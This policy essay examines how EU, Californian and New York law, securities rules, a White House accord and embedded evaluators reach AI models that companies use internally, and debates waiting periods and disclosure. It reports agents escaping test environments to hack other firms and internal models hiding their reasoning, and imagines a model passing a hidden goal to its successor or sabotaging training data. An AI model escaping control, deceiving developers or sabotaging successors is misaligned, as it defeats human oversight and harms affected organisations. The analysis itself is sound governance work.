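The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their makers must assess and reduce the risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will.

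All of this depends on whether a company has placed the model "on the market". Another term in the Act, "putting into service", includes supplying a system "for own use", but it applies to AI systems (a model together with its interface and tools), not to models alone. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a company's model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always connect an internal model to tools and code before staff use it for real work, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models.

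The same recital gives companies a counterargument. It exempts a model that its maker uses for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, so lawyers on both sides can cite it.

Companies can also invoke the Act's research exemptions. One covers systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Another covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper think neither covers a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial work, because the research then serves a product.

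This dispute may soon get its first test. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web noted that some lawyers consider such tests exempt as research. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to formally investigate both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The exemption looks strongest for a prototype that a company only ever tested, and much weaker for a model that hundreds of engineers use every day to write code for a commercial product.

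The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace, 3% is about $2 billion. A market ban wouldn't affect a model that nobody sells, but a fine would still matter to the company.

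Even if the Act covers an internal model, the Commission would receive little information about it. The code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, requires a detailed report with test results when a company places a model on the market. Until then, officials mainly have the company's safety framework, which the code describes as a "high-level description" of its processes. The company must update a model's report only if it judges that it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety.

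The code's rules on serious incidents are stricter. They apply throughout a model's life, so a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if it never meant to release the model. The company does not have to tell the public about the breach. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

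### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much clearer about internal use. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, including risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" and the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

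The company must also review its risk assessments before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". Anthropic described its plans for Mythos Preview as "widespread internal use", which surely qualifies. But it is unclear whether a team of ten directing 10,000 agents would count as extensive use if the company's 2,000 other researchers never use the model.

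The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. This is the closest thing in American law to a regular report on secret models. The office doesn't receive the underlying test results and has no means of checking the summary. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, so federal officials could learn about a model from the state.

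The reporting deadline would have helped little with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. If the company reported by calendar quarter, its summary was not due until after 31 March, and an accidental leak had already revealed the model publicly on 26 March.

SB 53 also requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessment, but only when they make the model available to a third party. They don't have to publish one for a model that stays internal.

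A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it must state whether the incident involved internal use. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. An incident that hurts nobody can still count if, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the model deceived its developer to get round controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. A company whose agents broke into another firm during a test could therefore plausibly decide it had nothing to report. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

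California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The European Union's rule for internal models is less clear than California's, but its penalty is large enough to matter to a large company.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, has almost the same provisions on internal use, including the undefined word "extensively" and the confidential quarterly summaries. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. Officials will therefore know which companies to ask,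 but they won't have a list of models. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a company could probably avoid it by keeping a model away from its New York staff.

### Whistleblowers

Officials who receive only summaries depend on insiders to tell them when a summary is wrong. Under SB 53, a company may not stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the employee monthly on their response.

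However, the protection covers only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes a safety researcher who tests a secret model for hacking ability, but probably not an engineer who uses the model and notices it hiding evidence of its actions. California's general whistleblower law may still protect an engineer who reports a breach of law to a government agency, but owning a dangerous model is not illegal, so an engineer who reports only that may have no protection. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

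Neither state's AI law protects employees who talk to reporters, which is how the public has learned much of what it knows about unreleased models. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, does protect people who go public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. But most people who work on frontier models live in California, and an American court would not apply the directive to their employer.

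Kwon and Casper doubt that even protected employees will come forward reliably. To do so, an insider has to recognise a problem, understand that it matters legally and accept a risk to their career. Someone who works on a model every day is well placed to recognise a problem, but may not know what the company put in its quarterly summary.

### What a listed company owes its investors

Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 brought it under the disclosure rules for listed companies. It must publish regular accounts, describe its material risks, and discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. These disclosures are public, unlike the state summaries.

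None of these rules requires a company to list its unreleased models or publish their test scores. Companies also have no general duty to reveal every material fact. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to disclose. It confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that leaving something out violates the main anti-fraud rule only if the omission makes a statement misleading.

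A company can therefore satisfy securities law with warnings that name no particular model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's filings also disclosed that it might withhold some models. A shareholder who read both would know that Anthropic might have a dangerous secret model, but not whether it did.

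The law is stricter about false denials. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the company had denied that it was discussing a merger when it was. Investors who had sold their shares before the merger sued because they had sold too cheaply. An AI company that told investors its best model was already on sale, while using a much stronger one internally, could face a similar suit from shareholders who sold before the stronger model became known. It would be safer for the company to decline to comment.

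Withholding a model might also show up in a company's accounts, even if the company never names the model. If customers left because the company had released nothing for two quarters, management would have to explain the fall in revenue, and analysts would guess the reason.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now owned by SpaceX. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

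The Accord covers models "during training and deployment", so a company can't easily argue that it excludes a model simply because nobody has bought access. In this respect it is broader than much of the legislation, but it creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

In early December the companies agreed dates with the government, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

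| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, choose an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the independent board committee |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies will hire them a month before the standards are due, and will write those standards themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had already argued in September that talk of "auditing" was premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. In January 2027, an AI auditor may only be able to say whether a company followed its own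 standards.

The public should see the plan for technical controls but may not see any of the auditors' findings, because the auditors report to the board committee. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the Accord leaves open whether those standards will become law.

### Risk reports

Some companies publish more than any law requires. Anthropic's regular risk reports are the main public documents about models it uses but does not sell, such as "Model 2", although the company redacts the public versions.

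Readers can rarely tell how much the omissions matter, but METR has read some of the fuller versions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR considered poor evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

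The August report shows what a public version can leave out. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

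In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public version of the report would be hard to call false, but it omitted this important doubt, and readers could not have inferred it from that version alone.

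### Embedded evaluators

METR could see all this because Anthropic had begun to admit embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed that every frontier company keep a team of them. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for competitors.

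METR's team had started by mid-October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six employees with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic instead wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI made similar arrangements in November.

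This tells a few outsiders far more than any statute does, and much sooner, but the public sees less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and state whether findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

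These terms stop a company from hiding a bad finding, but they don't let readers judge whether the finding is right. This matters here because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have read it differently.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors publish even less, since their findings about individual banks are normally confidential. But they work for a government that can order a bank to change. METR's staff are at Anthropic with the company's permission, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement. In November Amodei proposed that Congress require embedded evaluators.

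### Heron, if Larkfield never sold it

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company, lets its staff use its new model Heron from 1 January to 30 June 2027, then retires it without selling it. Larkfield is based in California, has an office in New York, sells older models in Europe and is listed on an American stock exchange. It has signed the Accord and the European code, and voluntarily does what Anthropic does. On 10 April, during a test, Heron's agents escape and break into another company's network. Nobody is hurt, and Larkfield finds out the same day.

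| Instrument | Who learns | What they learn | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission | Perhaps that Heron exists, and about the break-in | Two weeks after the training threshold; 15 April | Probably not |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the risk assessment | Around the start of April and July | Only anonymised incident totals |
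| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | A similar summary, and that Larkfield builds frontier models | On registration, then quarterly | Probably not |
| Securities law | Investors | Any material effect on revenue | The next regular accounts | Yes, but perhaps without Heron's name |
| The Accord | The auditor and a board committee | Whether Larkfield's controls work | No fixed date | Only the plan for controls |
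| Risk report | Everyone | What Larkfield decides to include | Within about six months | Yes, with redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | A few outsiders | Nearly everything staff know | Probably within weeks | Conclusions, with redactions |

If Larkfield accepts that the European code applies, it must report the break-in by 15 April. If the break-in meets the states' definition of a critical safety incident, Larkfield should report it to New York by 13 April and to California by 25 April. Its lawyers could dispute all three deadlines by arguing to European regulators that Heron is a research prototype and to the states that nobody was injured. The company whose network Heron entered would have no similar reason to avoid reporting, so it might well tell the public first.

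State officials should at least learn from the April and July summaries that Larkfield uses some powerful model internally, but the summaries need not include Heron's test scores. The only outsiders who would know how strong Heron was are the embedded evaluators and perhaps the auditor, all invited by Larkfield. The voluntary government reviews under the June 2026 order come before a release, so Heron would not go through one unless Larkfield asked.

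A company could hide Heron much better than Larkfield did. It could decline to sign the Accord or admit evaluators, keep the model away from its staff in Europe and New York, and limit it to a small team so that its use did not look "extensive". Only securities law, which permits silence, and California's quarterly summary requirement would then apply. A project that began in early April and ended in June could be over before the office received anything about it. If AI doubles the pace of research, as METR's figure of 1.97 roughly implies for Anthropic, those three months would bring as much progress as six months did before.

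Larkfield might also use Heron to build a successor, Egret, with Heron writing much of Egret's training code. If Larkfield put Egret on sale in September, SB 53 would require a public report on Egret's risks but not on Heron's.

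## Should AI companies be made to release or disclose their best models?

A company can follow every current rule while using a much stronger model than it sells and telling the public almost nothing about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would make companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would make them release the model first. Daniel Kokotajlo would have them publish what their internal models can do and let thousands of outside researchers test those models.

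### What companies would have to do

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The newest element is a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could later lengthen the period substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. The waiting period would not require a company to release or even announce the model.

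Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day period after training each model that advances the frontier. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between his advice and his company's practice to investors, who want new models soon. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) says the company wants that time to improve the models' alignment and better protect their weights.

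Patel responded two days later with an amendment that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. He would still let companies keep some models to themselves, take time to build safeguards, and make the public version refuse to do frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the same model with broader filters, had also been on sale.

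Kokotajlo's proposals, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, are more about what companies disclose than when they release models. Once a company's models reached agreed scores on certain tests, it would keep a public list of its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its models do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model still in internal use to look for faults.

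Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, which makes it possible to compare the delays:

| Rule | Earliest date Mythos could have helped to build its successor |
|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February |
| 14-day wait | 10 March |
| 60-day wait | 25 April |
| 90-day wait | 25 May |
| 90 days of public use | 7 September |

The first four dates assume that training ended when staff began using the model, though it probably ended slightly earlier. The last counts from Fable 5's release on 9 June and ignores the weeks when the government forced it off the market. Anthropic might have released Fable sooner if its own research had depended on it. Even so, Patel's rule would have changed the companies' schedules far more than Amodei's rule would have. OpenAI began training the successor to GPT-6 Astra six days before Astra's launch, so it could not have used Astra for that work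 under Patel's rule.

### Why openness might be safer

Outsiders can find faults that a company's staff miss. Kokotajlo thinks his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to judging whether the most powerful models are trustworthy. Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards slightly supports his view, but that fault concerned what users could extract from the model, and he worries mostly about what models might do on their own.

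Kokotajlo also worries that a small group with sole use of a superhuman system could try to take over the government, or could ask the system how to escape blame for earlier reckless decisions. He once thought the remedy was for good people to build such a system first, but he now expects even good people to be tempted. Disclosure would at least warn everyone else in time to object.

Release would spread power more directly, but Patel's exceptions limit how far. Suppose the imaginary company Larkfield released its model, Heron, but the public version refused to do AI research. Larkfield would still be the only company using Heron to build a stronger model. Customers would get better help with programming or science, and governments would get a good idea of what was coming.

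In a June 2026 essay, the AI Futures Project argued that safety checks at release come too late. Suppose Heron had a hidden goal and Larkfield used it to build Egret. Heron could give Egret the same goal, and Egret might be clever enough to pass even careful tests. Larkfield would also be under pressure from competitors and customers to release it. The group therefore wanted people to worry more about when a company starts using a model for research, and was wary of rules that delay only the public's access. It already favoured releasing models able to automate most AI research to the public before using them for research internally, which is close to what Patel proposed in December.

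### Does "too dangerous for the public" mean too dangerous for research?

Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with customers should trust it even less to build its successor. He compares doing otherwise to deciding a dog is too dangerous for the park and then leaving it at home with a baby. He says the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build the next one.

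A model can be unsafe to release but safe to use inside the company that built it. Suppose a company called Larkfield has a model, Heron, that does exactly what its user wants and has no aims of its own. Heron would help a stranger make a biological weapon if asked, so Larkfield should not release it without good filters. But Larkfield's engineers, who only want working training code, could use it quite safely. The "helpful-only" versions that companies already keep from customers are in roughly this position.

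The safeguards differ as well. To prevent misuse by strangers, a company trains the model to refuse, filters dangerous subjects and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. These measures would not catch a model that secretly plants a flaw in its successor's training data, because the work would look like ordinary programming and nobody would have asked for anything forbidden. To prevent that, the company needs to restrict what the model can access, review its code and monitor its reasoning. A company could handle one of these risks well and the other badly.

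Patel's argument is sound on monitoring. Companies use automated monitors to catch both misuse by customers and misbehavior by models, and a monitor that misses a customer's plain request for help with a weapon seems unlikely to notice a clever model's sabotage. The argument is also sound when a company withholds a model because the model itself misbehaves. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills feared this, and described internal models that hid their reasoning. There seems to be little reason to let such a model write the code for the next one.

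Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) partly supports Patel. It rates catastrophic harm from a model's own misalignment as less likely when customers use the model than when the company uses it internally. So Patel is right that internal use is more dangerous when the concern is misbehaviour, but customer use is probably more dangerous when the concern is misuse. Whether a withheld model should be off limits for research depends on why the company withheld it, which usually only the company knows.

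A period of public release without incidents would also be weaker evidence than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds Patel's essay very convincing overall but doubts this part. The doubt seems justified, because customers mostly ask for things other than AI research, and a model that wanted to sabotage its successor would have no reason to misbehave before it got the chance. If the public version refuses AI research, as Patel suggests it might, nobody would see it do the kind of work the rule is meant to make safe.

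### What a company gives away when it releases a model

The AI Futures Project's June essay takes the objections to release seriously and, on misuse, distinguishes biology from hacking. Defending people against a new disease is probably harder than defending computers, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering many defenders. In hacking, attackers and defenders often make the same requests, such as asking a model to find a flaw in a system, so filters that stop attackers also hinder defenders.

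Delaying a release gives defenders time to look for flaws, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing. The AI Futures Project concludes that holding back helps against misuse over weeks or months, has unclear effects over a few years, and is probably bad in the longer run because society would face a larger jump in capability with less preparation. It judged the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models to be quite low. A company that judged the risk to be higher would reasonably choose a longer delay.

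Releasing a company's best model speeds up its competitors' research, which shortens the time before anyone builds superhuman AI and shrinks the leader's margin. The AI Futures Project calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Filters that block requests for help with frontier AI research would reduce the help to competitors.

Patel expects his rule to calm the race between companies, but some of its effects would work against that. A leader that must show its model to everyone cannot build a long private lead, so its rivals have less reason to panic. However, those rivals would always have a recent model to learn from, so they would be closer behind.

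Foreign states can distill a released model too, and they may find the model easier to steal. Companies often release models through cloud partners as well as their own services, which can put copies of the weights on more machines that thieves might reach. But thieves can also steal an unreleased model, and the AI Futures Project notes that some models might be too dangerous even to train for this reason.

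Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased OpenAI prototype, is good evidence that internal models can be dangerous. It doesn't follow that releasing a model makes it safe. One idea among the insiders is to keep frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics. That would limit misuse, but it wouldn't remove the danger inside the company or the concentration of power.

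The objection that the AI Futures Project raised in June applies to Anthropic's current policy. The November pause on general releases has no fixed end date, but the company may use a new model for its own research after 14 days. Postponing its pretraining run slows the company down too, but if the release pause outlasts that delay, Anthropic's researchers will again be working with much better models than its customers have.

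### What each proposal would reveal, and who could check

| Proposal | What outsiders would gain | Main cost to the company | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Nothing directly | Slower research after each new model | Embedded evaluators or a government agency |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | The model's existence, its strength and access to it | A longer wait, the work of release, help to rivals | Anyone could date the release, but only people inside could check research use |
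| Kokotajlo's disclosures | Existence and strength for everyone, access for selected researchers | Public criticism, and rivals who know how far ahead it is | Researchers could check published scores, but not whether a model was missing |

None of the three would force a company to publish its training method. Amodei's rule alone would leave all four layers of secrecy intact, but the evaluators he wants in the same law would learn a lot.

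Any limit on internal use would disrupt more work now than in early 2026. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment firm Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. A ban on using the newest model for research would therefore affect one of the company's largest users. Investors did not seem alarmed by the milder steps of 30 November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a 90-day limit.

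Patel's rule has a more awkward effect on incentives, because work on safeguards, which now delays a company's products, would also delay its research. The company would therefore put its best people on safeguards, but it would also be strongly tempted to declare the safeguards finished too early. Officials would gain power over research as well. If the rule had been law in June, the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 would have stopped Anthropic from using Mythos to build its successor for as long as the department liked.

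A waiting period is hard to enforce from outside because outsiders can't see when a company first uses a model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the company send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight does. The company could then do nothing with that version except test its safety for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. An auditor inside the company could check the models its staff were running against the dated list of hashes.

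This rule covers every internal use, while Amodei's covers only research on more capable models. The wider ban would burden the company more, but an auditor could check it much more easily. Under Amodei's version, someone must decide whether a model that tidies up a data filter is doing AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recognises that its most ambitious option would need auditors who can make such distinctions.

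annawang's rule would also catch gains spread over many small updates, because it compares each new version with the last one that completed its wait. The auditor could also let a company use one particular version early in an emergency, for example to stop a harmful model that was already doing damage. None of this would expose a company that never filed a hash and kept the model away from the auditor.

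### How much time would a waiting period buy?

A rule that made a company wait before using a new model in its own research would delay that research by less than the length of the wait, because the company could keep using its previous model. Suppose Larkfield's previous model made its research 1.6 times as fast as people working alone, and its new model, Heron, makes it twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, Larkfield would do 60 × 1.6 = 96 days' worth of human research instead of 120. Heron could make up the missing 24 days' worth in 12 days. The rule would matter more if each model were far better than the last.

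Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Lifland similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. He estimates a delay of only two or three days from the postponed pretraining run, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

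Amodei had argued in September that slowing down for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, his waiting period would provide a few months of delay. It might still do what he wants in an emergency, because it would limit how often a model could build its successor. He calls it a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. However fast its models became, a company could complete at most about six such generations a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

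The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for the 14-day promise. He assumes that six generations separate today's models from one that humans can no longer stop, and that no progress happens during each wait. Anthropic's offer would then delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days. By Gould and Bostock's reckoning, this estimate is too generous. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's ideas for legislation but calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

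Lifland and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public usually gets a comparable model within nine months, so this rule would remove most of the research advantage companies gain from secrecy without forcing anyone to release a dangerous model early. It would do little for openness, because companies could still hide what they had built.

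Another approach is to limit how much computing companies use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies report how they divide their computing and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that capping the capability share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they think even that is probably too little. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as equal to or slightly better than delays on using new models, and would combine the two if politics allowed. A cap would also push computing towards customers, giving a company more reason to sell its best model.

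Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China in the meantime, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US could slow research without losing its advantage, which rests on having about nine times as much computing power as China. That argument depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China, and earlier controls on fast computers did not hold for long.
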